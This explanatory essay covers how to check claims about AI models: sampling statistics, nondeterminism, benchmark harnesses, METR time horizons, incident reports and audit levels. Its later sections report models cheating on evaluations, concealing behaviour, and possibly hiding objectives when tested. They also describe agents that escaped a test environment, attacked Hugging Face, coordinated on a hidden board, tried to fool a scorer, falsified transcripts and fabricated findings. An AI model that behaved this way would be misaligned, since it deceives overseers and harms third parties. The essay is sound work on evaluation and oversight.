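(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

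For 12 of 200, this gives 3.5% to 10.2%.

Suppose the landlord tries 20 times and sees no invented temperatures. If the true rate is 6%, the chance of this is 0.94²⁰, or 29%, so he has hardly any reason to reject her claim. He needs 49 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| True rate | Chance that 20 runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
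| 3.5% | 49% | 85 |
| 6% | 29% | 49 |
| 10.2% | 12% | 28 |

He should plan for 85 runs, because her figures are consistent with a rate as low as 3.5%. He also shouldn't expect to match her count. If both of them made 200 runs of a model with a true rate of 6%, their counts would differ by ten or more about one time in twenty, and a count of 5 against her 12 would not be unusual.

All this assumes that each run has the same chance of going wrong. Suppose she used ten logger files, 20 times each, and all 12 cases came from one of them. The rate would then be 60% for that file and zero for the other nine, and a landlord who tested only those nine could run the model all week without seeing a failure.

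Real models behave this unevenly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, makes six independent runs of each task. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tenant should therefore report her count for each file as well as the total.

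### Claims that a model never does something

A few runs can be enough to show that a model can do something. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into it in all 12 attempts. If the true success rate were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

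The Institute tested models without the guardrails that OpenAI builds into the public versions, so an outsider who repeated the test with a public version might see the model refuse. Engadget also reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved "every run it finished", which excludes any runs it started but did not finish.

It takes many more runs to support a claim that a model doesn't do something. Suppose the landlord makes 300 runs with no invented temperatures. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so he can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs put the upper limit at about 3/*n*, so he would need 30,000 clean runs to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, a service handling a million such requests a day would produce a hundred invented temperatures.

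When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a test it had built of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It said the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The drop is too large to be luck unless the test was tiny, but readers can't interpret the 0% without knowing the number of runs. Twenty runs with no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

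These limits also apply only to inputs like those in the test. If all of the landlord's 300 files had gaps of an hour or less, he has learnt almost nothing about what the model does with a gap of three days.

### Models that behave differently when tested

More runs and more varied inputs don't help if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidelines now call for evidence that behavioural tests can't supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides such an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. In terms of the landlord's calculation, the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1, however long the record is.

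They restrict the argument to claims of absence. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put limits on its bias.

One reply is that clean tests still rule out the models that don't hide their objectives. Imagine 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden objective. Half of those 100 conceal it perfectly under test, and the other half act on it in at least 1% of runs. After 300 clean runs, at most two or three of the models that don't conceal it should remain, along with all 50 that do and the 900 harmless models. The chance that a model with a clean record has a hidden objective has fallen from 10% to about 5.5%, but no number of further runs would bring it below about 5.3%. The reply therefore works only to the extent that concealment is rare, and the tests can't establish how rare it is.

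METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol offers some evidence on this. The model openly cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these tendencies were so easy to detect, because this suggested that more serious ones would also have been detected. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learnt to evade detection. Seth and Sankarapu make a similar point.

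Some recent evidence supports their side. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware of evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A model has to be aware of a test to hide something only during tests, but this awareness doesn't prove that it is hiding anything.

Seth and Sankarapu also discuss the objection that aviation and medicine manage with test results and probabilities. They answer that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. They propose adding evidence from inside the model, for example from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which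 outside testers seldom have. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a probe can give the same result every time without measuring the right thing.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should in principle give the same answer every time.

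Identical requests to an AI model often give different outputs, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) list this dependence on order among the reasons outputs can differ, along with the scheduling of work on the chip and the way servers process several customers' requests in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the answer may depend on how busy the server is. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and every token after that may be different.

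Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an openly available model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were the same, though the model ran more slowly.

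Alves and colleagues work for a company that sells a service based on this kind of repeatability. Each request to the service fixes the software, the type of chip, the sampling settings and the random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices. A checker reruns the request on the same type of chip and compares the two outputs byte by byte. This works only if the checker has access to the model, which rules out most of the leading commercial ones. (Proving which model produced an output is a separate problem.)

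The landlord can check the tenant's claim of 6% by comparing rates, but he would have to reproduce a particular transcript exactly to confirm that it was genuine. So if a claim depends on a single striking conversation with a commercial model, others often can't rerun it. At best, they can find out whether similar conversations are common.

A developer can also change the model behind a product, the system instructions or the output filters without changing the product's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first draft of their paper, accuracy on questions asking whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

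The change was real, but the researchers misinterpreted it in their first draft. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. Neither score therefore measured the ability to tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor could work this out because the researchers had published their questions and the models' answers.

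The tenant can guard against updates by asking for a dated version of the model, where the developer offers one, and by recording the date of each run. She could also rerun ten fixed prompts every week, which might alert her to a change. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can repeat her runs only if the developer has released the model for download. Without that release, they can only re-analyse her transcripts, so she should save them in full while the model is still available.

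### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median for people who completed that level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

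In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote as it played. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest part.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
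|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all of the gap is due to the harness.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement.

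ARC Prize uses two harnesses for different purposes. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the other to find out what a model can do with its developer's own tools. It now publishes both scores with labels. Its software for running the tests is open source, so outsiders can see what each label means.

Human scores depend on the rule in the same way. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI used the published logs of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true because the first figure measures whether people can solve a game at all, and the second measures how efficiently a typical person plays.

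### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

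1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, the chance reaches 80% on tasks of half an hour. The horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

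| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model passes three of its six runs on a 20-hour task, two of them by cheating. Its success rate on that task is one in six if the cheating runs count as failures, one in four if they are excluded, and one in two if they count as successes. METR had very few tasks this long, so a handful of such decisions could move the whole curve. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and considers any measurement above 16 hours with those tasks unreliable.

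Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible rule if the question is whether the model can do the work. But a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have succeeded honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A checker who wrote a stricter prompt might get a different time horizon from the same model and tasks.

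The choice of tasks also affects the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated earlier results after enlarging its collection of tasks and changing its testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

METR released a further update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a new set of tasks, so the difference between them and Sol's 11.3 hours is not a reliable measure of progress.

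The update also includes tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. These grades are the opinions of METR's staff, so others could check them only if METR released the designs and the reasons for each verdict, as Carlisle did with his decisions about medical trials.

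A horizon is also valid only for tasks like those METR uses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites figures from inside two AI companies, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, which fits METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and outsiders can't rerun either company's tasks.

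### What others found in the records

METR publishes the raw data behind its time horizons and the code that analyses them. On 29 November a pseudonymous writer published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis that uses both. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts and excludes people who failed. ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust, since counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

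Readers don't need to know who ErnestScribbler is, because the new code is public too. The post discloses that an AI model wrote nearly all of it, which is a good reason for somebody to check it. One untested suspicion is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to find out.

Errors can be in the code as well as the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting code. The code had included a penalty that pulled the estimates away from the values that best fitted the results, which nobody could have found by looking at the chart.

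Transcripts can reveal problems that are not obvious from scores or code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten much more complicated games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what two OpenAI staff found when they read some of the attempts. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

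OpenAI changed both settings, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company stood to benefit from a higher score and was recommending its own features, but it described the two changes precisely enough for others to test. ARC Prize now reports results with those features alongside its standard results.

### What to hold back

AI companies train their models on text from the web, so if a test's questions and answers are published, a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. ARC Prize publishes some of its games and keeps others back for official scores. METR also keeps some of its tasks private, and for openly available models it looks for a hosting company that won't retain the data.

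But outsiders can't examine hidden questions, so they have to trust the tester's word that the questions are fair. A tester can reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the questions now and the questions themselves when it replaces them. Letting anyone generate new questions by the same method is better still. For example, the tenant could publish a short program that deletes random hours from a logger file, and each checker could then make files that no model has seen.

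Some prompts are too dangerous to publish straight away. If a claimant finds wording that reliably makes a model give instructions for a weapon, she should send it to the developer first and agree on a publication date. In the meantime, she can publish the count, the grading rule and a hash of the full report.

However, the developer's fix may make her result impossible to repeat. After the fix, a sceptic who tries the prompt will see a refusal whether or not the original claim was true. She should therefore ask a third party acceptable to both sides to rerun the prompt and keep the transcripts before the developer changes anything.

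## AI incidents and internal tests that only the developer can see

Nobody can rerun an AI incident the way a third party can rerun a prompt before the developer changes the model. When AI companies report what their systems did in an attack or an internal test, they are in the position of a landlord whose boiler has flooded the basement and who tells everyone that a faulty part was to blame. The flood happened once, the landlord keeps the maintenance log, and he would have to pay for the damage if the log showed that he had skipped a service.

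His account is still evidence, but its strength depends on whether it serves his interest. Suppose he would blame the part 60% of the time if it was at fault and 20% if it wasn't. His statement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 10% probability that the part was at fault to 25%. Now suppose he admits to skipping the service, which he would do 30% of the time if he had skipped it and 1% if he hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which would raise a 10% probability that he skipped it to 77%. Company reports are harder to weigh because they often contain both self-serving statements and admissions.

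*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many colleagues, 2020) proposes ten mechanisms to help AI developers make claims that outsiders can verify. Four concern institutions: outside audits, exercises in which people attack a system to find its faults, rewards for reporting problems, and incident sharing. Three concern software, including audit trails that record how developers built and tested a system. The other three concern hardware, such as secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. Companies have since begun to share incidents, but some of their reports are much easier to check than others.

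### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps.

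The report names none of the targets, gives no grounds for attributing the campaign to China and doesn't explain how Anthropic confirmed the successful break-ins. It bases the 80 to 90% figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and "activity patterns", but includes no table of requests or rule for counting them.

The rule for counting Claude's share of the work matters a good deal. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours on a task and a person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share in both examples would be between 86% and 99% if measured by time, but zero if measured by who gave the final approval. "Tactical work" presumably excludes the approvals, but a checker with all of Anthropic's logs would still have to ask what the company had counted.

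Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let others look for the same intruder in their own systems. Defenders use them for protection, but others can also use them to check a claim. If a company found matching traces in its logs from September 2025, it would have evidence of the intrusion that didn't come from Anthropic.

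Anthropic doesn't explain the omission. It says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". There are good reasons not to publish such traces, since they can identify a victim or show an intruder how he was detected. They might also have been less useful than usual, because the group relied mostly on widely available tools that many others use. But a government agency or an outside security firm could still have examined the traces in confidence and published a statement about them under its own name. Without that, the people Anthropic notified may be able to confirm the account, but readers have only the company's word that it notified them.

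Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, which is a particular weakness in this case. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. So a log in which Claude records a successful break-in isn't good evidence of one until somebody compares it with the victim's records.

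The company admitted that spies had fooled its product by posing as legitimate security testers, which is embarrassing. But the report also serves the company's interests, because it presents Claude as capable of the work of entire teams of hackers and argues that the same abilities make it crucial for defence. The admission that Claude made things up is probably the most believable part, because it weakens the report's main claim about what Claude can do.

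Anthropic has corrected at least one detail in its announcement, which originally said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers couldn't have found the mistake themselves because they had no access to the requests.

### A break-in with two sets of records

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. AI agents are models that software allows to take actions such as running commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which drew on the company's own log of more than 17,000 events, said the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it didn't know which model the agents were based on.

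The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an environment where it was testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July led it to the cause, and that it informed Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and promised a technical report, which it published on 26 August.

Hugging Face wrote its account first, without knowing who was responsible, so it couldn't have fitted that account to OpenAI's. OpenAI had read the disclosure before it investigated, so the two accounts aren't fully independent, but each company's computers had recorded the break-in from a different side. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruder on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts show them losing access that day. OpenAI also reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded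 four private code repositories. Hugging Face could dispute those figures if OpenAI had invented them.

| What a reader can look for | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it first | The developer | The victim |
| Named victim | None | Hugging Face |
| Records outside the developer's control | None cited | The victim's log |
| Outsiders who read the AI's transcripts | None named | METR and Redwood Research |
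| Technical evidence in public | No indicators of compromise | Code and system evidence from the victim |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, supplied most of the public technical evidence. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that Hugging Face's report included specific lines of code, while OpenAI's was almost all text and left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

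OpenAI disclosed some damaging facts that only it could have known. On 27 June, more than a week before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The report also includes a claim more favorable to OpenAI, that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators thought some of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit.

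### What OpenAI showed METR and Redwood

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

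OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how much damage the agents did or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

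The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could request data and talk to staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them two main records:

- a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and private reasoning of one agent.

OpenAI selected the transcripts. It began with about 80 and soon added another 200, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much this selection left out, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an author.

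The sample was small, but by Wilson's method three out of fifteen is compatible with a true share of 7% to 45%, so the transcripts almost certainly covered less than half of the attack. OpenAI searched harder and found six of the fifteen authors, then ran a larger test of its own, which put the share at roughly 30%. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had used a simple search for any agent that had touched the message board during the test. When the investigators repeated the check, agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

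A draft based on the first set would have used less than half of the evidence, and OpenAI might not have realised this either. The test worked because OpenAI had already handed over one record that could reveal gaps in the other. It was better suited to catching careless selection than fraud, since a company that deleted both a message and the matching transcript would have passed. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

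The agents had also tampered with the records. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands or outputs. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July.

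### What the investigators concluded

The joint report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Both figures come fairly directly from the records, but the report's conclusions about motive are less certain.

According to a later account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. This was a sensible guess, since the company could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. METR, however, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

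The underlying figures are less one-sided than the summary. The investigators had the reasoning of 100 agents classified, but didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully. All 100 had joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most agents. 97 expressed interest in the scorer, but 89 also expressed interest in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% and solutions or past attempts for roughly 30%. Hugging Face's explanation was therefore incomplete and probably wrong about the main motive, but many of the agents do seem to have been looking for answers as well.

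The classifier was OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than three people could read in six days, so they had Sol do most of the reading and spot-checked what they could. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, including reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive.

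The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. This weakens some of the reassuring findings. For example, the searches found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely about evading people. Sol would have produced the same result if it had read the transcripts too charitably. If OpenAI allowed it, a second team could search the same transcripts with another company's model, which would be unlikely to share all of Sol's blind spots.

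The investigators also couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They didn't see the transcripts of the agents that compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The broader investigation METR had called for would have traced the behaviour to its causes in training and assessed the company's remedies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

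### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Internal measurements raise the same difficulty as incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

To check the figure, an outsider would need the list of work Anthropic rated, the record of who did what, the instructions given to the rating model, and some way to weigh a five-minute job against a month-long project. All of these are inside the company.

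The rating model's mistakes could greatly change the reported share of work led by Claude. If the model correctly labels 90% of the work Claude leads, but also labels 10% of the work people lead as Claude's, a reported 26% would mean a true share of 20%, because 90% of 20 and 10% of 80 add up to 26. If it mislabelled 20% of the work people lead, the true share would be under 9%.

The February figure is some protection against this. If the same model had rated February's work by the same rules and wrongly credited Claude 10% of the time, the figure could hardly have been below 1%. A constant error therefore can't explain the rise, but the error may have changed between February and August. If Claude wrote more of the project records in August, a model reading them might give it more credit than it deserves, much as Sol sided with the agents it was reading about.

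An outsider could test the figure without seeing all the work. Anthropic could let an independent reviewer draw 200 pieces of work at random and have people rate them without knowing the model's verdicts. If the raters judged that Claude led 52 of them, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's share would be about 20% to 33%. That would be enough to confirm the rise was real, though the result would still depend on Anthropic's list being complete and on its definition of "leads".

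### Four levels of audit

An auditor examines a company's private records on behalf of everyone else. Auditing was one of the ten mechanisms that Brundage and co-authors proposed in 2020. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some of it confidential and much of it needs an expert to interpret. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit can establish.

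| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, months | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
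| AAL-3, years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Unknown methods of evasion |

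The cheaper levels mostly catch honest mistakes and are much less effective against fabricated evidence. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and cited METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

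The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. Its three investigators read far more of the agents' private reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor needs to, but they spent only six days on one incident and didn't assess the company. Even so, they used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. A whole AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost that much, so the estimates may be too low for incidents that produce millions of pages of transcript.

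The paper also warns that an accurate audit of one system can give a false picture of the company, partly because companies run many models at once and an auditor may look only at the best known. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June could have been accurate without mentioning it. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance of finding it, since AAL-2 covers past incidents and includes interviews with security staff, some of whom already knew about the agents' message board.

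For GTG-1002, an AAL-2 auditor could have checked the 80 to 90% figure against a sample of the group's requests. But even the deepest access to Anthropic would not have shown what happened on the victims' computers.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

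An embedded evaluator could avoid some of the problems of the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended, and spent their first two visits on a selection that turned out to cover less than half of the attack. An evaluator already on site could have asked for the message board to be copied before the agents gained administrator access, or drawn the sample of transcripts without waiting for an invitation. An evaluator could also follow the ratings behind a figure such as the 26% from month to month and notice if the method changed.

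A pledge can leave important terms open. An evaluator who can read everything but needs the company's permission to publish is useful to the company but of little use to anyone else. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may, over time, start to give them the benefit of the doubt. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, which is likely to be when the evaluator has found a problem.

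Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California has taken up the registration of AI auditors. A legal duty is harder to withdraw than a pledge, but a law that requires an audit without requiring much access may produce the equivalent of AAL-1, which relies on what the company says. A register lists who claims to be an auditor and could give people somewhere to complain, but it can't show that the auditor on a particular job saw enough.

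### Who pays, who understands and who may publish

Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay their fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

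METR takes no payment for such work, apart from the free computing, but it depends on companies for access. In a footnote, METR says its investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Removing the fee doesn't remove the pressure on an auditor who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure more than any rule about money.

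Competent auditors also tend not to be independent, because the people who best understand these systems mostly work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. The investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the data had been put together and OpenAI's model, Sol, to read it. They could do the work only because OpenAI switched off the safeguards that had at first stopped Sol from analysing material about hacking. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. This would widen the pool of auditors, but building a large one would probably take years.

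OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the joint report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. On the first page, they also stated whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and reported that it had not. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the redactions, which is easier than trusting OpenAI because METR had less to lose from publishing the redacted passages.

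A commenter on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing these terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US air crashes, and suggested that the law should require both after serious incidents. The board lets aircraft manufacturers help establish the facts, but it can demand records and writes its own conclusions.

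In this case, OpenAI's involvement in the drafts did some good. It replicated the finding that most of the relevant transcripts were missing and then supplied them, though it could have held the investigators to their original two days. But if it had refused, the investigators could have reported that their evidence was incomplete, and nobody outside the company could have found out what the missing transcripts contained.

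## Proving something about evidence that stays secret

A claimant may have a good reason to keep evidence secret. A hospital has to protect its patients' privacy, an AI company doesn't want rivals to copy its model, and nobody should publish the design of a nuclear weapon. The tenant's temperature readings could reveal which nights she spent away from home, and she might not want her landlord to know that.

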